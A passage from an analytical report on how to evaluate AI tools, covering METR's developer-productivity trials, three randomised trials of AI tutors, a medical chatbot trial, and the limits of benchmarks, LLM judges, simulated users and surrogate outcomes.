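Some researchers respond by making trials faster. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, which reports the Medly trial, used four-week trials that teachers ran themselves, with a platform that assigned the students and produced the class reports. The students were revising material they had already learned in class. Northcutt and colleagues kept one trial open and added new AI tutors as they became available, instead of setting up a new study for each model. Students who use a tutor added later are best compared with others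 who enrolled in the same weeks, because early and late recruits may differ. Neither approach shortens the wait for results on an exam a year away.

### METR's developer trials

METR ran into several of these problems when it tried to repeat one of its own trials. The original used data from February to June 2025 and involved 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools. Each developer therefore worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers didn't blur the comparison.

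METR (2026) reports that tasks took developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI was speeding them up, and METR found that they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

The follow-up began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers' tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers' tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

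Both intervals include zero. METR thinks developers were probably getting more help from AI tools by early 2026, but it calls the new data an unreliable signal and only very weak evidence of how much more. The change from +19% to −18% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the tools improved within a year.

The main reason is that developers had stopped wanting to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

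To see the effect of withholding, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, six routine tasks take 9 hours each and the other four take 4 hours each.

| Tasks the developer submits | Total hours without AI | Total hours with AI | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| Six routine tasks and one of the other four | 70 | 58 | 17% |
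| Six routine tasks only | 60 | 54 | 10% |

The random draw is fair in every row, and the trial correctly estimates the saving on the tasks developers submit. Developers withhold tasks before the draw, which damages the trial's external validity but not its internal validity. If they keep submitting only routine work, a larger trial will only narrow the interval around 10%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This damages internal validity, because if developers give up on the hard tasks in that condition, only the easy ones remain and AI looks less useful than it is. Construct validity was also a problem. Developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how many hours a task had taken.

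METR concludes that its raw estimate is probably a lower bound on the speedup. This assumes that the tasks developers held back were really the ones where AI would have helped most, but the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers the assumption some support. It found a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 6% overall. The predictions therefore seem to contain some information, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger gap, and gives no margin of error.

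TFD also roughly adjusts for the missing work and estimates a speedup of about 20%, assuming that half the sample is missing and that the missing tasks had speedups similar to the largest in the data. Selection could therefore plausibly hide an effect of that size, but no analysis of the submitted tasks can reveal how long the others would have taken.

METR lists six ways forward. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse. It could give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit but would be less realistic than using their own projects. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would reduce the selection of tasks, but more developers would refuse and statistical power would be lower. The other three options are records of how people already use AI, questionnaires,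 and tests of what AI agents can do alone.

METR has since tried the questionnaire, surveying 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, they gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The gap is another matter of construct validity, because a gain in speed may not bring an equal gain in value. For example, AI might let a researcher build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

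A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it again relies on self-reports. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The survey is good evidence of how much these workers believe AI helps them, but much weaker evidence of its actual effect.

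### What practitioners report, and what they propose

Paskov and colleagues sorted the difficulties their 16 interviewees described into nine challenges and rated each from one to three stars by how specific it is to language models. One star means ordinary trials face the same problem and the standard remedies mostly still work. Two stars mean the problem is familiar but the standard remedies fall short. Three stars mean the problem arises from the nature of language models. The ratings are the researchers' own judgment, not a vote among the interviewees.

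| Challenge | Validity at risk | Rating | A proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks cover only part of what matters | Construct | ★ | Shared libraries of tested tasks |
| Choosing a control when AI is everywhere | Construct | ★★ | Agreed conventions for controls and baselines |
| Recruiting the right people | External | ★ | Natural experiments |
| Participants differ in AI skill, and it changes | Internal, external | ★★ | Measure skill, train participants |
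| The model changes during the trial | Construct, internal | ★★★ | Versioned snapshots |
| Control participants use AI or learn from those who do | Internal | ★★ | Separate the groups, block sites, reward compliance |
| Participants' expectations affect results | Internal, external | ★★ | Adjust in the later analysis |
| Secrecy limits what researchers publish | External | ★ | Fuller reports for approved readers |
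| Results go out of date or don't transfer to other models | External | ★ | Repeatable set-ups with explicit baselines |

The only challenge with three stars, that the model may change during the trial, is also one of the easiest to solve in principle. The provider can promise to keep a *versioned snapshot*, a fixed copy of the model with an identifier, running until the trial ends. Researchers can then be sure that every student had the same tutor. But this depends on the provider's cooperation, and freezing the model makes it more likely that the result will describe a product nobody uses any longer.

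Some interviewees suggested an amnesty at the end of the study for control-arm participants who cheated by using AI. They can admit it without losing their payment or facing another penalty, and the researchers can leave out their data. Leaving out these data works best as a check on the main result, which should still count everyone.

*Natural experiments* use differences in access that researchers didn't create. Companies often release a product in phases because they can't supply everyone at once. If the order depends on something like server capacity rather than on who is keenest or most able, researchers can compare people who already have the product with people still waiting for it. A company that chose the order by lottery would have a randomised trial at little extra cost. Neither approach requires people to give up a tool they already rely on, which was METR's main difficulty.

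The comparison ends when the second group gets access. Since the tutor's trial relies on an exam a year later, the second group of schools would have to wait until then for the tutor, and their pupils might find another chatbot in the meantime.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, just as METR was starting its follow-up. The list of nine challenges covers control participants who secretly use AI, but not the problem METR then met, which was people refusing to join because they might have to work without AI. The sample may partly explain this omission, since only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company and 14 worked at institutions in the United States. Refusal probably deserves its own entry as more people come to depend on AI.

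### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials that reported results in 2026 show that a finding from one place can be hard to apply in another. In Sierra Leone, Google tested Guided Learning, a mode of its Gemini chatbot that uses questions to lead students towards an answer. In Tennessee, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. At the University of Maryland, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) tested a course assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

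| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Grades 6 to 8, in remedial mathematics | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Unit assigned at random | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within 18 schools | 30 instructors |
| How students met the AI | In lessons that teachers planned, working in pairs | One click away during supervised practice | Optional, on the course website |
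| Use | 69% reached 12 hours | 96% tried it, but most used it seldom | About 15% ever used it |
| Control arm | Standard lessons | Remedial sessions, often with other software | Similar courses without the assistant |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Outcome | Independent mathematics test | District mathematics test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

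Chance could account for all of the difference between the first two results. The 95% interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, which includes the Tennessee result. The Sierra Leone estimate is 0.17 SD higher than the 0.084 SD that Oreopoulos and Low found in their second year, but the margin of error on that gap is about ±0.24 SD.

If the gap is real, total time probably doesn't fully explain it. Treatment classes in Sierra Leone used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, and treated students in Tennessee spent about 11 hours practising on Khan Academy in the second year. But the Tennessee students mostly did exercises without using Khanmigo, the AI tutor. The median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

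Oreopoulos and Low estimate that students in the Tennessee trial gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor, Khanmigo, found an average gain of 0.005 SD per hour, and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used the website most efficiently. The website's exercises could therefore explain the whole Tennessee gain. Khanmigo may also have contributed, but the trial can't separate the two effects because treated students received the exercises and the tutor together.

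The control groups also differed. In 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, at least some control students practised with other mathematics software, so the tutor was compared with a fairly strong alternative. In Sierra Leone, which is short of qualified teachers, the control classes had standard lessons. The treatment classes there got tablets or computers, work in pairs and specially planned lessons as well as the AI. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training can't explain the result, but any of the other differences could have contributed. Google describes the treatment as a combination of teaching structure, teachers, classmates and AI.

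Differences between the students are another possible cause. In Sierra Leone, the effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD in a student's starting score. The Tennessee students began about 0.7 SD below their district's average. Applying the Sierra Leone pattern to them gives 0.26 − 0.7 × 0.195, or about 0.12 SD, which is much closer to what Oreopoulos and Low found. The calculation is only suggestive, since 0.7 SD below average doesn't mean the same level of mathematics in both places. The Tennessee trial found no clear difference in benefit between weaker and stronger students, although its data could rule out only large differences.

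The Maryland result is harder to explain because only 15% of students used the assistant. If it lowered only their grades, an average effect of −0.37 SD would require users' grades to fall by about 2.5 SD on average, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, considers the large negative effects implausible for this reason. He also notes that about 40% of users had only one session, and that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode (by default, it just answered questions).

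One alternative explanation is that having the assistant changed how instructors taught, which would also affect students who never opened it. Another is chance, because grades depend heavily on who teaches and marks a course, and the trial had only 30 instructors, however many students they taught. If average grades vary between instructors of similar courses by 0.4 SD, the margin of error with 15 instructors in each arm would be about ±0.29 SD. That is the same size as the drop Liu and colleagues found across all courses, which was not significant at the 5% level. The larger drop, in sections of the same course, was significant but comes from part of the sample.

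Students' recorded participation on the course website also fell, by 0.90 SD. Liu and colleagues worry that the assistant displaced useful work. But their measure counts activities that instructors set, such as discussions and quizzes, so it would also fall if instructors in the treatment arm happened to set fewer. Playtech.ro's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report on the trial, notes that the share of assignments students handed in did not differ significantly between the arms, which fits this explanation better than a collapse in effort.

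The Maryland trial is therefore reasonable evidence that offering this assistant in this way didn't raise grades, but poor evidence that AI tutoring harms university students. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found a benefit when instructors designed the AI themselves (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*).

When trials take place in different places, the program, users and setting can all differ at once. Studies that compare two versions of an AI in the same setting isolate the program's effect better, but their results don't agree either. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a trial with 95 undergraduates studying construction engineering. Students who had AI with a structured way of prompting it scored 0.86 SD higher on a later test than students with lecture slides alone, while those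 with unguided AI scored only 0.09 SD higher. In another trial in the review, neither version clearly beat the control (−0.12 SD for guided AI, 0.04 SD for unrestricted access). Guidance may help, but most students given Khanmigo, which also guides them instead of giving answers, seldom asked it anything.

Low use limits what any tutor can do, but that doesn't mean heavy use causes large gains. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of another AI tutor, Goblins, among 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less. Nobody assigned the amount of practice at random, so the frequent users may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

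For the school considering a tutor, the most useful detail in these trials may be how students came to use it. A school that copies the scheduled, teacher-planned lessons from Sierra Leone has some reason to hope for a gain, though perhaps a smaller one if its pupils already have good software. One that only puts a link on its website is closer to the Maryland case. To find out how much the teacher's role matters, researchers would have to randomly assign classes in the same schools to teacher-planned or optional sessions, with either the AI tutor or ordinary practice software. They would also need to wait for the exam a year later, since none of the three trials measured what students remembered that long after they stopped using the AI.

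## Replacing people with benchmarks, AI judges and simulated users

A developer who can't wait a year for exam results can score an AI tutor in an afternoon without recruiting anyone. The usual methods are to give the tutor questions with known answers, have another model grade its work, or have another model play the pupil. Each method leaves out part of what happens when a real pupil uses the tutor.

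### What goes in and what comes out

A *question-and-answer benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The model answers the questions, and a script calculates the percentage it gets right. MedQA, the most widely used such benchmark in medicine, consists of questions from medical licensing exams. A version for the tutor could use questions from old science exams, and the score would measure how much science the model knows. Because no pupil takes part, the score would not show whether the tutor can find out what a pupil has misunderstood or whether the pupil follows the explanation.

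An *LLM judge* is a large language model that scores a program's output, such as the transcript of a tutoring session. It is usually also given a *rubric*, which lists the qualities to score. The judge returns a number for each quality or picks the better of two outputs. It replaces an expert reader and can judge thousands of outputs a day. But a transcript ends with the session, so the judge has no information about what the pupil remembered afterwards.

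A *simulated user* is a language model instructed to play a person using the program. It receives a role, such as a patient with certain symptoms, and exchanges messages with the program. The score depends on the outcome of the conversation. This proxy includes the back-and-forth that a benchmark lacks, but it replaces a person's behavior with a model's imitation of it.

The rules a simulated patient follows matter a great deal. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulated patient that sorts each message from the AI doctor into one of ten categories, looks up the relevant facts in a patient record and writes a reply. It answers a specific question with the fact requested, and asks the doctor to be more specific if the question is vague. The researchers scored the simulator on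 whether it answered completely, volunteered nothing extra and denied symptoms that were not in the record. A simulator that scores well on these measures follows such rules more strictly than most real patients would.

*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the simulation closest to the tutor's task. An AI doctor explains instructions for leaving hospital to a simulated patient with a set level of education, health knowledge and emotional style. The simulated patient then answers ten multiple-choice questions written by clinical experts. With 18 different models as the doctor, average exam scores ranged from 53% to 85%. A developer could test a tutor in the same way, but the simulated patient answers with the whole conversation still in its input, whereas *DischargeSim* cites studies in which 40% to 80% of real patients soon forgot or misunderstood what they had heard. To simulate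 an exam a year later, the developer would have to decide how much the pupil forgets, which is a large part of what the trial is supposed to find out.

Developers often combine these methods. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates a chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care, and uses GPT-5.2 for the chatbot, the simulated patient and the judge. This arrangement is cheap, but if the model misinterprets a symptom, the same error may occur in all three roles. People also evaluated 40 of the study's cases.

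### Individuals, averages and rankings

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on what it has to predict. A teacher may want to know an *individual's outcome*, such as whether a particular pupil will benefit from the tutor. A school wants the *program's average*, which is how many marks the tutor adds per pupil on average. A developer choosing between versions needs only the *ranking of programs*.

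A proxy can succeed at estimating how much each program helps and fail at picking the better one, or the reverse. Suppose tutor A raises exam scores by 0.20 SD and tutor B by 0.25 SD. A simulation that predicts 0.40 SD for A and 0.50 SD for B doubles both effects but picks the right tutor. One that predicts 0.24 SD for A and 0.21 SD for B is off by only 0.04 SD each time but picks the wrong tutor.

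### A trial of medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether chatbots help members of the public decide what to do about symptoms. It compared benchmarks and simulated users with a human trial.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. The researchers merged these lists into an answer key.

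Between August and October 2024, researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK, who took part online, to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control arm that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control arm used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants read one or two scenarios written as if they were the patient, chose a healthcare service and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Each arm produced 600 responses. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the answer key.

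The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions to the models with no participant in between. Finally, they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, running ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, 300 in total.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
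| Participants using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control arm | Higher than participants using the models | No significant difference from participants using the models |

Participants in the control arm had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a chatbot (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people with a chatbot succeeded, that ratio would imply a success rate of about 47% in the control arm.

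The conversations went wrong at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with 95% when given the full scenario. Participants then left the correct suggestion out of their answers about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants did little better than picking from the suggestions at random, as 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were correct.

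Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which details matter. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. In another case, two people described the same dangerous headache to GPT-4o. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

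The 60-point gap between models alone and participants probably overstates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, so longer lists had more chances to match, and participants typed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was about 12 points for the choice of service, which is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of five options. The participants were also acting out a scenario for £2.25. People who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or stress might make them do worse.

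The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from the MedQA benchmark and compared each model's score with the results of the people who used it. Across scenarios, the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the benchmark questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

The simulated patients came closer to the human averages but were still too successful. They chose the right service 57.3% of the time, about the same as the models alone, whereas real people using the models scored about 12 points lower than the models alone. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did.

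Bean and colleagues then checked whether scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were also easier for people. For the choice of service, a simulated score ten points higher went with a human score two to three points higher. For naming conditions, they found no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model. With GPT-4o, the slope for naming conditions was −0.01 with a margin of ±0.34, which rules out a close match but not a weak relationship.

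This comparison tested whether simulation predicts a program's average on each scenario. It can't show whether simulation would rank programs correctly, because it included only three chatbots, and people did about equally well with all of them.

### What the age of the models limits

The three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The trial therefore can't show how well people do with a current chatbot, or whether they would now beat the control arm. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users will do better too.

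The models' age matters less for the finding that a model can do well alone and badly with users. The models already scored 95% on these scenarios when working alone, so more medical knowledge would have helped little. Better results with users would have to come from better conversations, in which the chatbot asks about the missing symptom and makes the right suggestion hard to overlook. Newer models may well be better at this, but we can't tell from a MedQA score.

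Google has tested chatbots designed to hold such conversations. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built one that asks for context before answering people's own health questions. In a randomised, blinded comparison, participants rated it more helpful, relevant and tailored to their concerns than a baseline AI. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a larger study, which Google offered to 5,960 US adults through its health app. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the ordinary chatbot's and about as safe.

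Both studies involve real users, but they measure opinions of the conversation, not whether people made the right decision. In Bean and colleagues' trial, opinions did not reflect how well people decided. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they were no better at choosing a service and worse at naming conditions.

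Tests without users can also show that a newer product's advice is bad enough to reject without a trial. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health in which the product directed more than half of emergencies to care within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or relatives in the scenario played down the symptoms.

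### How well judges match experts

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing it with human experts. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 47 experts, who wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe and spent more than 4,000 hours grading the answers of six models. Two experts graded each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and also against a checklist. The researchers then gave the same grading task to another model, DeepSeek v4-Pro.

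The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, but it exaggerated the differences. The experts' average grades ran from 3.04 for the weakest model to 4.14 for the strongest, and the judge's from 2.72 to 4.54. A developer could have used the judge to pick the best of these models, but not to measure how good it was.

Agreement was weaker on single questions. Arnal and colleagues measured it with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.35 between two experts and 0.48 between the judge and a typical expert. Ignoring ties, this means that two experts agreed on the order of about 68% of pairs, and the judge and an expert on about 74%.

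Arnal and colleagues attribute the judge's higher figure to its exaggerated scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because τ depends only on order, and stretching the scores leaves the order unchanged. The judge may also be more consistent. A judge that put the six models in the same order on every question, regardless of the particular answers, would often match the experts' order.

Yao and colleagues checked their judge on 49 pairs of simulated hospital conversations. It agreed with clinicians about which conversation was better 79.6% of the time, where random guessing would give about 50%. The two clinicians agreed with each other 85.7% of the time.

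Both studies used expert opinion as the standard. This is reasonable for a business memo, because experts decide what counts as a good one. It is less reasonable for the tutor, because experts' ratings in StudentBench did not always match what students learned, and an AI judge that imitated those experts perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Two studies from 2026 compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a benchmark for AI customer-service agents. Each task gives the user a goal, such as changing a flight or returning an order. A script then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state.

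Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators attempt the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models as the user, reaching 77.8% with some of them. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with only 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give every detail at the start and to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas a real customer might complain.

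The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. The researchers also rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and it predicted the agent's success less accurately.

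Even the human figure of 63.6% comes from a proxy, because a script scores whether each conversation succeeded. When people judged the conversations, they rated 71% of those the script had marked as failures as successful, and a third of those it had marked as successes as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator alone could move an agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. The researchers also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 shopping tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on success rates with simulated users that ranged from 0% to 100%. The average with simulated users was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% average for US participants.

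Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in that average. With people in the US, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Some of this pattern probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks, because they ran each one only five times. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs in about a third of cases, making the task look impossible.

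How closely the simulation matched real users also depended on who those users were. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If simulated pupils have the same bias, a tutor could seem to work equally well for everyone in simulation and still work badly for real pupils who write differently from the model.

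*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which training a simulator to write more realistic messages markedly lowered agents' measured performance. Researchers now also collect human conversations to test simulators. *ConvApparel* (2026), for example, contains more than 4,000 shopping conversations.

### Simulated people in social science experiments

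The best evidence for simulation comes from experiments in which people read something and then answer questions. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. For each experiment, they had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer after reading each version of the material. They then subtracted one group's average simulated answer from another's, as researchers do with real participants.

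The simulated effects correlated strongly with the 469 real ones, and the predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. In an earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the correlation was 0.85. It remained high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just repeating results from that data.

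However, the simulations consistently overestimated the size of the effects, which correlation doesn't measure. If the real effects of three messages are 2, 4 and 6 points and the simulation predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is still 1. A researcher who relied on these predictions would pick the right message but recruit only a quarter of the people needed for a trial.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many interventions at once. Megastudies more closely resemble a developer's problem of choosing among many candidate programs. The correlations were lower for these studies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

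Simulation is also less reliable for effects that vary between people. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A tutor helping weaker pupils more than stronger ones would be an interaction. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 picked the right outcome about 78% of the time for a set of published field experiments, but did worse on studies about gender or outside Western countries.

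Making simulated people more realistic doesn't necessarily help. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found only a weak link between how closely simulated answers resembled human answers and how accurately they predicted the effect of an intervention. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. The mismatch was larger for behaviour than for stated opinions, so simulated pupils may be a poor test of a tutor that works only if pupils practise. Training on real data is more promising. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues) trained a model on individual answers from past experiments, and its predictions for new studies moved 36% closer to the real distribution of answers.

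A researcher can also skip the simulated people and ask a model to forecast the result. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found that GPT-4's forecasts for one large experiment had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models forecast the results of new economics studies, nearly all randomised. The models were given each study's registered plan but not its results. On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 from predicting the average effect of the other papers.

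These forecasts are about as accurate as a simple trial with 140 people in each arm. Their average squared error was 0.0145 after Vivalt removed the part that came from noise in the studies themselves. A simple trial with *n* people in each arm has an expected squared error of 2/*n*, which is 0.0145 when *n* is about 140. The comparison is rough, since a few papers with large errors dominate the average.

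A forecast like this could give a school with no trial results a useful first estimate of what an AI tutor might achieve. It would help a developer much less. The forecast depends on a description of the study, so two versions of a tutor that fit the same description get the same forecast, even if one of them confuses its pupils.

### Which predictions researchers have tested

| Study | Proxy | Human evidence | What it tested |
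| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bean and colleagues | Benchmark and simulated patients | Participants' decisions | Each program's average, by scenario |
| Arnal and colleagues | LLM judge | Experts' grades | Ranking of six programs |
| Yao and colleagues | LLM judge | Clinicians' preferences | Which of two outputs is better |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated customers | Success with real users | One program's average |
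| Seshadri and colleagues | Simulated customers | Success with real users | One program's average, by task and group of users |
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | Simulated survey participants | Effects in experiments | Average effects and how they compare |
| Vivalt | Direct forecasts | Effects in experiments | Average effects |

None of these studies tested whether a proxy can predict an individual's outcome. Vivalt mentions work by Chetty and colleagues (2026) that comes closer, using "digital twins" to predict how people in job training would have fared without it. For the tutor, that would mean estimating the exam score a pupil would have got by studying as usual.

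The evidence on rankings is also limited where developers need it most. Arnal and colleagues' judge ranked programs correctly, but only by the standard of expert opinion. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each compared people with simulators using a single agent. If a simulator overstates every agent's performance by the same amount, its ranking will still be right, and a few human results would be enough to correct the averages statistically. If it overstates some agents' performance more than others', for example agents that rely on customers to volunteer every detail, the ranking can be wrong. A ranking that holds for today's programs may also fail once developers train new ones to score well with the simulator.

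Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. This is affordable in customer service, where a conversation takes minutes. For tutors, the check needs several programs with known effects on exam scores, and separating two similar tutors takes thousands of pupils. Researchers can therefore check a simulator fairly cheaply on tutors that differ widely, but a developer refining one tutor usually has to choose between versions that are almost equally good.

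## Using early outcomes in place of late ones

A developer who doesn't trust simulated pupils can test the tutor on real ones and measure the results sooner. Researchers still recruit students and assign them at random, but they use an early measurement, such as scores on practice problems after a week, instead of an exam a year later. An early measurement that stands in for a later one is called a *surrogate outcome*. It could allow dozens of rounds of testing a year instead of one, and random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the tutor's effect on practice scores. However, it is hard to know what that effect implies for the exam.

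### Prentice's condition

Medical researchers met this problem long before AI developers did, because a cancer trial that counts deaths can take many years. They often measured an earlier outcome, such as whether tumours shrank, and justified it by its correlation with survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter standard. A test on the earlier outcome, called a surrogate, should find an effect if the treatment affects the final outcome and no effect if it doesn't.

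To achieve this, he required that once researchers know the surrogate, the treatment carries no further information about the final outcome. Let *W* record whether a student has the tutor, *S* the practice score and *Y* the exam result. The condition is:

P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome, or it would be useless. In the tutor's case, take all the students who scored 70% in practice. Those who had the tutor and those who didn't should go on to get the same range of exam results. This holds if the tutor affects the exam only by way of whatever the practice score measures:

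tutor → practice score → exam result

A second path breaks the condition:

tutor → practice score → exam result

tutor → less work without help → exam result

If students with the tutor stop struggling through problems alone, those who scored 70% in practice will do worse in the exam than untutored students with the same score. The tutor might also have benefits that practice scores after a week wouldn't reflect, such as making students enjoy science and read more of it at home.

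Prentice gives the example of a cancer treatment with life-threatening side effects, which affect survival other than through the tumour. He also says that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a practice score might be a good surrogate for comparing two textbooks but a bad one for comparing a textbook with a chatbot.

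The condition can fail even without a second path. Suppose motivation raises both practice scores and exam results. Among students who scored 70% in practice, those without the tutor reached that score unaided, while some of those with the tutor needed its help. The untutored students are therefore more motivated on average and do better in the exam. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such hidden causes leads researchers to overestimate long-term effects.

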